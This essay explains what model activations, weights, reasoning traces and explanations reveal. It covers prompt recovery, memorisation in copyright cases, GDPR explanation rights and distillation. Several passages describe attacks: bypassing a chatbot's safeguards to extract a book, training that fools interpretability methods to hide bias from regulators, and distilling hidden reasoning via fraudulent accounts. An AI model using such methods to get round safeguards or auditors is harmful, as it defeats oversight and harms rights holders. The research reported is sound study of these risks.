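An auditor who receives a model's activations to look for faults often receives someone's conversation too, because anyone who also has the weights can often recover the exact words from the activations. Some companies nevertheless treat activations as a form of privacy protection because the numbers look nothing like text. The weights themselves hold only a small part of the training data, and courts in Munich and London have reached different conclusions about whether they contain copies.

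### Why different prompts give different activations

Many of the steps inside a network can lose information. The phone company's toy network, for example, computes a = 0 and b = 8 for an applicant with no income and four missed payments. It computes the same values for an applicant with an income of 4 and five missed payments, so nobody could tell from the activations which of them had applied. Language models also contain steps that can produce the same output for different inputs, and researchers often assumed that the models' activations lose information about the text in the same way.

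Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, in which the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In such a model, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The theorem has four conditions:

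- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every function in the network is smooth in a strict sense called real-analytic, which excludes the toy network's max(0, …).
- The developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The result holds "almost surely", which means that some weights do give two different prompts the same activations, but the probability of ending up with such weights is zero. Suppose a model had a single weight w, and two prompts gave the activations w and w². These would be equal only if w were exactly 0 or 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing either value.

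The proof extends this reasoning to billions of weights. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues show that at least one choice of weights gives different activations. The difference between the activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. A function of this kind that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The weights that make the two prompts collide, or produce the same activations, therefore form a set with no volume. The same is true of the colliding weights for all pairs together, because the number of pairs is finite. Gradient steps stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but they cannot turn a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not create collisions.

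Real models don't fully meet these conditions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that the guarantee does not cover training that clips gradients or uses low-precision numbers, both of which are common. Storage is also limited. A list of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, and specifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Above roughly 7,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible lists, so some prompts must share one. Almost all possible prompts are gibberish, though, so this limit gives little protection to someone who typed ordinary sentences.

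In practice, collisions are very hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none. Von Strauss also found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced only a small number.

Much the same proof works for a model's full list of output probabilities, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). A developer who discloses that list may therefore also reveal any hidden instructions that came before the user's text.

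### How much text researchers have recovered

Different prompts produce different activations, but recovering a prompt from them requires the model's weights, much as reading an encrypted message requires the key. Each token's activations depend only on the text so far, so someone with the weights can recover the prompt one token at a time, trying tokens until one reproduces the recorded activations. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 128 million checks, whereas testing whole prompts would be infeasible.

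Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 small, an old model. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took an average of 28 seconds to recover. They also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights. Their method needs the activations at every position. In theory, the activations at the last token are enough to identify the prompt, but the researchers left the problem of recovering it efficiently from those alone for future work.

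*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports a lower rate, with 73% of 100 ten-token prompts recovered exactly from GPT-2 small. The shortfall came from the search method, since considering more candidate tokens raised the rate to 96%, and Nikolaou and colleagues' program recovered all 100 prompts. Most of the errors were in common words such as "the" and "of", while names, technical terms and digits were recovered more accurately. That is bad for privacy, because a reader can easily guess a missing "the" but not a missing surname. Słowikowski and Majewski could also check a recovery without seeing the original prompt, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing its activations with the original ones.

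Larger models and longer texts offer little protection. Some services run a model's first layers on the user's own device and send only the activations to a server, partly to keep the text private. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with patients' questions to doctors, which averaged 112 tokens, and recovered more than 99% of the tokens from a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model to recover most of a 4,112-token medical prompt, scoring 86.9 out of 100 for matching tokens.

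Dong and colleagues consider a safety auditor who secretly stores activations to read users' prompts later. Such an auditor may not need the weights. The researchers fed their own texts to the model, recorded the activations, and trained a second model to translate activations back into text. The second model scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but this approach works less well when the training texts differ from what users write.

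Chat services also store similar numbers outside audits. They keep some of what a model has computed for earlier tokens in a KV-cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute it for every new token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes several ways to reconstruct a user's input from this cache.

Companies also store **embeddings** for use in search, each a list of numbers that represents a whole passage. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tried to turn embeddings from commercial services back into text without access to the services' weights. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health-related ones often followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", so the rates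 for real medical notes could be different.

Adding random noise to activations can prevent text recovery, but it also makes the activations less useful. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 noise settings on activations from single layers, and none provided both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. On GPT-2, Bell's attack recovered 94% of the texts from clean activations and none with one type of noise, but that noise was at the extreme of high privacy and low usefulness. *SpliTEE* (2026), which combines noise with protected hardware, also reports that strong noise left no substantial text to recover, even when GPT-5.4 tried to clean up the result. With noise this strong, an auditor would probably lose many of the small differences that an audit depends on.

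### Whether stored activations need the same protection as prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties as someone handling the text itself. This is hard to dispute for a company that runs its own model and stores the activations at every position. The GDPR takes into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and this company already has the weights needed to recover the text. A company that promises to delete a conversation but keeps the activations has not really deleted the conversation.

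The conclusion is too broad for some other recipients. A regulator might receive activations for only one token, or an average over thousands of conversations, and the recovery methods above work on neither. A probe's finding that a text is 77% likely to be formal reveals almost nothing about its wording. The theorem shows that full activations identify a prompt, but not that a particular recipient can find it, so it doesn't settle these cases. It is better to judge a disclosure by what the recipient could recover with the material and computing power they have. An auditor with both weights and activations should therefore handle the activations as carefully as a chat log.

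### What people could learn from their own activations

Suppose someone used the GDPR's right of access to ask for the activations from their own conversation. For 1,000 tokens, the numbers passed between the layers of Llama 3.3 70B would take up about 1.3 gigabytes. Decoding them would recover the person's own words, which are probably still in their chat history.

A model's internals can also reveal what it has inferred about the user. Someone who asks about arthritis and pension withdrawals may never mention their age, but the model may still estimate it and adjust its answer. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) used linear probes to read such estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. There is a good argument that these inferences count as personal data, because they relate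 to an identifiable person whether or not they are correct. A wrong inference could also explain a strange or patronising answer.

The raw numbers are still a poor way to find out. The person would need a suitable probe or one of the tools that put activations into words, whose output includes false claims. Even an accurate probe can detect an estimate that had no effect on the answer. The activations also reflect everything else the model was processing, including the developer's hidden instructions and any documents it fetched, which may concern other people. Under the GDPR, giving someone a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others. The company would help the person more by running the probe itself and reporting the result and the probe's error rate.

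### How much training text weights contain

Weights cannot contain all the text a model learned from. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at four characters per token. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, less than 1/400 of that. Most of the text therefore cannot be recovered word for word, but models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data.

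Someone with the weights can test for a suspected passage without waiting for the model to produce it. They give the model the preceding text, look up the probability of each correct next token, and multiply the probabilities:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model assigns a probability of 99% to each token in a 50-token passage, it will produce the whole passage verbatim about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure drops to about 0.5%. A high probability for a long passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the passage is a formula or a list that anyone could continue.

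*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. An average across books would hide this difference.

Queries can sometimes extract as much. *Extracting books from production language models*, a January 2026 paper, reports near-verbatim recovery of 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. These models are old now, but the gap between them illustrates a problem with relying on queries. A refusal may mean the model has not memorised the text, or only that its developer has trained it not to repeat it. Someone with the weights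 can calculate the probability the model assigns to the text even if the model refuses to repeat it.

Both methods work best for someone who already has the text. A novelist with access to the weights could check in an afternoon whether a model has memorised their book, but no known method lists everything the model has memorised.

### Whether weights are personal data

Famous novels are an easy case for memorisation, but models can also memorise personal data. In 2021, researchers extracted real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2. If weights count as personal data, a developer who gives them to an auditor is also passing on information about the people in the training data.

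Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model's weights do not count as personal data. As Nikolaou and colleagues summarise its position, training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations, and it "remains doubtful" whether any records that people can extract are personal data. On this view, people can demand access to a system's inputs and outputs, or correction of them, but have no such rights over the model itself. Nikolaou and colleagues add that this reasoning covers only training data in weights, so a company that stores its users' activations cannot rely on it.

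Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

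The Board's test fits the evidence better. Whether training produces abstract numbers does not matter if they can make the model repeat a phone number. Under this test, a model could be anonymous behind a well-guarded interface but not after its developer publishes the weights, because anyone could then calculate token probabilities or train away the refusals. However, the test takes a lot of work to apply. Extraction experiments can prove that a model has memorised something, but a failed attempt may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt.

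### Whether weights contain copies

Two courts considered a similar copyright question within a week of each other. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which OpenAI's chatbot reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and that their parameters only reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole.

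The Munich Regional Court decided that memorised lyrics inside a model are a reproduction. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form. The probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court did not extend this exception to training the model.

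On 4 November, the English High Court ruled in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). The court still had to decide whether the model was itself an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

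The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Munich court's view of memorisation as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The two courts do describe weights in incompatible ways, but they were answering different questions. GEMA had shown that the model could reproduce particular lyrics. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy because its developer made copies while training it, even if no copy remains inside, so its argument did not depend on recovering any particular photograph. An English court with strong evidence of memorised images might reason differently. The Munich court would have had less evidence to rely on if the chatbot had not produced the lyrics.

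Neither ruling has settled the matter. The OpenAI judgment was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The same Munich court again found memorisation on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, but that judgment was not yet final either, according to GEMA's lawyers at RAUE (2026). In England, Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the case was about to reach the Court of Appeal.

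The Freelance reports that the court in the Suno case compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of a work as numbers. According to Pinsent Masons, some copyright experts reject the idea that models store works, because the information is scattered through the model, which assembles an output only in response to a particular prompt. Scattering alone is a weak objection, because the numbers in a JPEG file don't look like a picture either until software decodes them.

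A JPEG file can be decoded without any hint of what the picture shows, whereas a chatbot may need half a song in the prompt to produce the other half. The longer the prompt has to be, the more of the song comes from the user instead of the weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the same weights file could therefore contain a copy of one song but not another, so a court would have to check each work separately.

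## What affected people and users can do with an explanation

The rights holders in these copyright cases knew which works to look for. People whom a company rejects because of an automated score usually don't know what to look for, so they have to ask for an explanation. Whether they can use the explanation depends on its form and on whether anyone can check it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

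In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court documents as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

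The agency had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explained very little and was probably also wrong, because the score indicated very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

A Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should give CK the data about her that it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before hers and the six months after.

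The CJEU put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. Under its ruling, people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and it must be clear enough for them to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company isn't excused because its calculations are complicated. The explanation has to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

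The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find this standard met if the agency told CK how much the result would have changed with different data. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, presents this as a requirement, but the CJEU offered it only as an option.

The words "actually applied" may matter most, because they rule out a plausible general account of how credit scoring works. The explanation has to be faithful as well as readable. If the Vienna court confirms that CK's real profile differed from the score she received, the agency must also explain the difference.

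### How national courts have used the ruling

Two months later, a German court used the standard to order specific disclosures. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a first-instance judgment, concerns a woman who applied to one bank after another for loans of about €3,000 and was refused each time. The court ordered SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, to list the data behind each score and state what the score would have been without each item. If removing any one of several similar entries made no difference, SCHUFA had to group them and give the score without the whole group. The court also awarded her €3,000 in damages.

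In late 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden considered a case in which SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a credit score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no negative payment records for the applicant. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA has to rank the data by their influence on the score and explain how changes in the data would alter the score, but may keep its formula secret. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, adds in its summary that abstract or general information is not enough.

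By then SCHUFA had announced a simpler score that used twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points that people could add up themselves. This weakened its argument that it could not explain the old score. Complaints have continued under the new score, and Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, devoted a report to them in June 2026, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. The plaintiffs already had tables of their scores, the types of data used and the default risk attached to each (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026), but they wanted to know how the method worked. The court partly overturned the earlier judgments, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that a court in Dresden must hear the cases again.

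According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the decisive question is whether a company relied heavily on the score when deciding about the contract. Commentators disagree about who won. Schebitz sees higher hurdles for consumers, while Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now but that the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case.

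Applicants rarely know how a bank reached its decision, so it matters who has to prove that the bank relied on a score. The Bayreuth court had presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise.

### One refusal explained in three ways

A small example shows what each kind of explanation is good for. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.5 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 1 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at current address

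and accepts anyone who scores at least 1.0. An applicant with an income of €2,000, one missed payment and three years at the same address scores 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the lender refuses.

If the lender discloses only the formula, the applicant can challenge the rule itself, for instance by objecting that it penalises people who have recently moved. They can also enter their own details. Someone who has never missed a payment would get 1.6 and realise that the lender's records must be wrong. But they couldn't tell which record was wrong, even if they knew their official score was 0.6, because a wrongly recorded missed payment and an income wrongly recorded as zero both give that score.

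A list of contributions would show a loan applicant +1.0 for income, −1.0 for missed payments and +0.6 for the address. The applicant could then demand that the lender delete the missed payment, but without the acceptance threshold, they wouldn't know whether the deletion would get them the loan.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Here, the lender could write "With no missed payment, we would have accepted you", since the score would be 1.6, or "With an income of €2,800, we would have accepted you", since the score would be exactly 1.0. Both sentences are easy to understand, and the applicant can act on them by disputing the missed payment or applying again after a pay rise.

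Counterfactuals are also easy to misread as complete. Suppose the applicant has lived at the address for five years but the lender's records are out of date. Correcting the record would raise the score to 1.0 and secure the loan, but neither counterfactual mentions the address, so the applicant would have no reason to check it.

When a formula has only three terms, the most useful disclosure is the formula and the recorded data, because the applicant can work out everything else from them. The CJEU's objection to formulas makes sense for complicated ones, which most people could not use this way.

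### Why the arithmetic breaks down in a network

In the lender's formula, a missed payment lowers the score by one point whatever the applicant's other details are. Even the phone company's toy network doesn't work like this. Its rejected applicant scored 1, and would score 4.5 without one of the two missed payments and 6 without both. Under an order like the one from Bayreuth, the company would have to report the score with each missed payment removed in turn. Each would then seem to lower the score by 3.5 points, and the two together by 7, although removing both adds only 5.

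There is no single correct way to divide those 5 points between the two payments. SHAP, a popular method, averages each payment's effect over the orders in which they could be removed. Removing either payment first adds 3.5 points and then removing the other adds 1.5, so each gets 2.5. This treats the payments equally, but someone who took the 2.5 as a forecast would expect correcting one payment to produce a score of 3.5 instead of the true 4.5.

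The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has about a million combinations of inputs to include or leave out. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10^301, so any method of this kind can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Removing a token also has no clear meaning. Deleting "not" from a sentence in a job application reverses the sentence, so it doesn't show what the model would have done without information about that point.

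Counterfactuals are more useful because testing one only requires running the model on an edited input, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompts. However, a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so an edit may only change how often an error occurs. A person disputing a single answer would need many more runs to show that change.

### How a provider can choose a flattering explanation

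A lender can mislead an applicant without lying. In the example, "You would have needed two more years at your address" is as true as the other two counterfactuals, so a lender that expects complaints about the address rule can mention income instead.

Lists of contributions leave even more room for choice because many methods measure each input against a comparison group. The table shows the same applicant's contributions under the same formula, using invented averages for two groups.

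| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every input | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| All applicants (€3,000, 0.2 missed payments, 6 years) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Young applicants (€1,600, 1 missed payment, 1 year) | +0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |

Each row is correct, since the contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score of 0.6 and the comparison score. In the last row, the missed payment has no effect, because the average young applicant has one too. A lender that wanted to avoid a dispute about its payment records could choose that row.

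In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found the same freedom in real software. They applied four explanation methods to one person's result from one model, which predicted income from 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large role, while DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. Neither was wrong, because the methods define influence differently. A provider can also change the explanation through a method's settings, the comparison data and the exact shape of the model.

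Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who may sue. The bank has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest. They also argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so even an expert with full access could not find one.

This is convincing for lists of contributions, but a counterfactual is either true or false, because the model either accepts the applicant at €2,800 or it doesn't. The provider can still choose which true counterfactual to disclose, but it can't make a false one true without changing the model.

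A determined developer could do that as well. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes extra training that drastically alters what explanation methods show while barely affecting the model's accuracy. A developer could use it to hide a bias from a regulator, who could not detect the change from the explanations without the original model or the training data. If the bias still affected the predictions, though, a regulator who could query the model might find it without the explanations, by changing one input at a time.

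An applicant normally has one decision and one explanation, which is too little to check either. CK had grounds for suspicion because a very good score contradicted the refusal. A carefully selected explanation would have matched the refusal and given her no such clue. To check the claim about €2,800, somebody has to run the model with that income, and they have to vary the address as well to discover that the lender left it out of the explanation.

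Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation properly could usually test the decisions directly, and would hardly need the explanation. For an individual, a sensible compromise might be a form that recalculates their score when they change their details, although enough queries would reveal the formula.

### Whether seeing the workings helps people catch errors

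Even an honest and complete explanation may not help people notice that a model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups used a model that considered either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its multipliers either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation could account for any differences in how well they did.

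People who saw the multipliers of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment was chosen to produce a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's multipliers had the information to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

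The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail overloaded people, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

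The participants were strangers estimating prices for a small fee, unlike an applicant contesting a refusal. The applicant already knows whether they missed a payment, much as participants in the third experiment had formed a view before they saw the model. The results probably give more reason to worry about the bank employee who reviews the complaint. The GDPR gives people the right to have a human reconsider certain automated decisions, and a reviewer who studies the model's workings first may be less likely to notice its error.

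### Displays of what a chatbot infers about its user

Chatbot users may want to know what the chatbot has inferred about them, even though they rarely receive a formal decision they could contest. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that lets users see and change these inferences (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). Next to an ordinary chat window, it shows the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

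The estimates come from linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B, an older open model. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on about 13,900 conversations in which language models simulated users with known traits. To estimate a trait, the software adds an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applies the probe to the activations at its last token.

Users can also set a trait, for instance gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again. To produce the new answer, the software adds a multiple of a second probe's direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers. In a test with 30 questions per trait, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers produced with opposite settings and matched them to the right kind of user 93% to 100% of the time. Some effects were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and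 connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

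Many participants used the controls to test how the chatbot treated other kinds of people, and nearly half found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three got more detailed answers when they set gender to male. A man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw on the dashboard that the chatbot had estimated his gender as female. The estimate was wrong, but it explained the suggestions.

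Participants rated their desire to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five described the experience as uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. People trusted the chatbot more when its estimates of them were accurate, and often trusted it less after they found it stereotyping. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently or use the controls less.

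Users can run their own counterfactuals with the controls, which gives the provider less opportunity to select convenient ones, though the provider still decides which traits to display. The changed answers show that pushing the activations towards "low status" can shorten a holiday, but not that the chatbot's own estimate affected the original answer. The researchers chose how hard to push, and the chatbot's estimate was weaker, so it may have had no effect.

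Users can run a similar test without access to activations, by stating a different age or gender in the prompt and comparing the replies. Five participants compared the two methods and said they preferred the buttons because they didn't have to keep typing out their details. But without the display, a user may not know that the chatbot has classified them as a woman, and so has little reason to try the test.

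## What competitors gain from internals and from explanations

An explanation that lets a rejected customer check a decision can also help a competitor copy the model that made it. For a credit formula with a few inputs, one accurate explanation may reveal the whole formula. Nobody could describe a large language model that completely, and competitors gain much more from other material. Weights help them most, followed by the model's written reasoning if they can get enough of it, then logits and activations, and finally explanations in words. This order mostly reflects how much work a competitor would still have to do before it had a product to sell.

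### Weights as a finished product

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and the companies that use these models show what a business gains from weights it didn't train. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a joint report on American companies that use these models.

*Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash reported spending at least $5,000 running each of 25 Chinese model families. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its flagship model,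 Composer 2, by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 further on code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

The savings can be large. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, spent so much on models that its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on the open weights of Kimi K3 (Constantin, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, 2026). A million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Fortune, 2026). A company with the weights can also run a model on its own hardware without paying the developer.

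The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The public learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an outside developer identified it. Comparing the two models' weights could also have shown the relationship, but only to someone who had both sets.

These companies used what Chinese developers gave away, so the comparison with a leak is imperfect. A business that got a rival's weights from a court file could hardly build a public product on them. Free alternatives also make leaked weights less valuable, because a company that can easily switch models gains only the leaked model's advantage over the best free one. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to another model almost at once, although replacing a model built into a larger system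 could take up to six months.

Weights also don't include the training data, the code that prepared it or the lessons of failed experiments, which the developer needs to produce the next model. Chinese labs have the weights of all their own models and still have to buy data. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites an unconfirmed Forbes claim that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from these labs.

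A company that builds on someone else's weights depends on that developer's next release. Newer Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A leading developer that already has a comparable model might gain more from a rival's training methods than from its weights.

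### Reasoning traces and distillation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These **reasoning traces** are text, not internals, but developers often keep them private too. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that commercial services typically show only the final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. Traces can contain hidden instructions or private information, and they are valuable for **distillation**, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs or internals of another to give it similar abilities. A student learns much more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

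Zhang and colleagues tested how well hiding reasoning traces prevents imitation. They collected 10,000 answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for $173 and had another model write plausible reasoning to go with them. They then trained two small open models on the result. The invented reasoning did not have to match GPT-5.4 mini's own, as long as it was useful for training.

The table shows the students' scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry. R1 is an open model from DeepSeek that shows its full reasoning.

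| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Its answers with reconstructed reasoning | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's answers with its own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Both student models got worse when trained on answers alone and improved when trained on reconstructed reasoning, so hiding the traces did not prevent imitation. But R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and R1's own traces worked at least as well as the reconstructed ones in three of the four comparisons, so an imitator could have used R1 instead. The method also did not improve either student's score on programming problems.

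Imitators are more likely to target a model much stronger than any they already have. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues treated R1's traces as hidden and reconstructed them with help from a much weaker model. Qwen's JEEBench score rose from 28.3% to 36.3% after training on the reconstructed traces, and to 43.7% after training on the real ones. Hiding the traces therefore removed about half the benefit. For Llama, the reconstructed traces worked as well as the real ones.

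The distillation campaigns that developers reported in 2026 were far larger than this experiment. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

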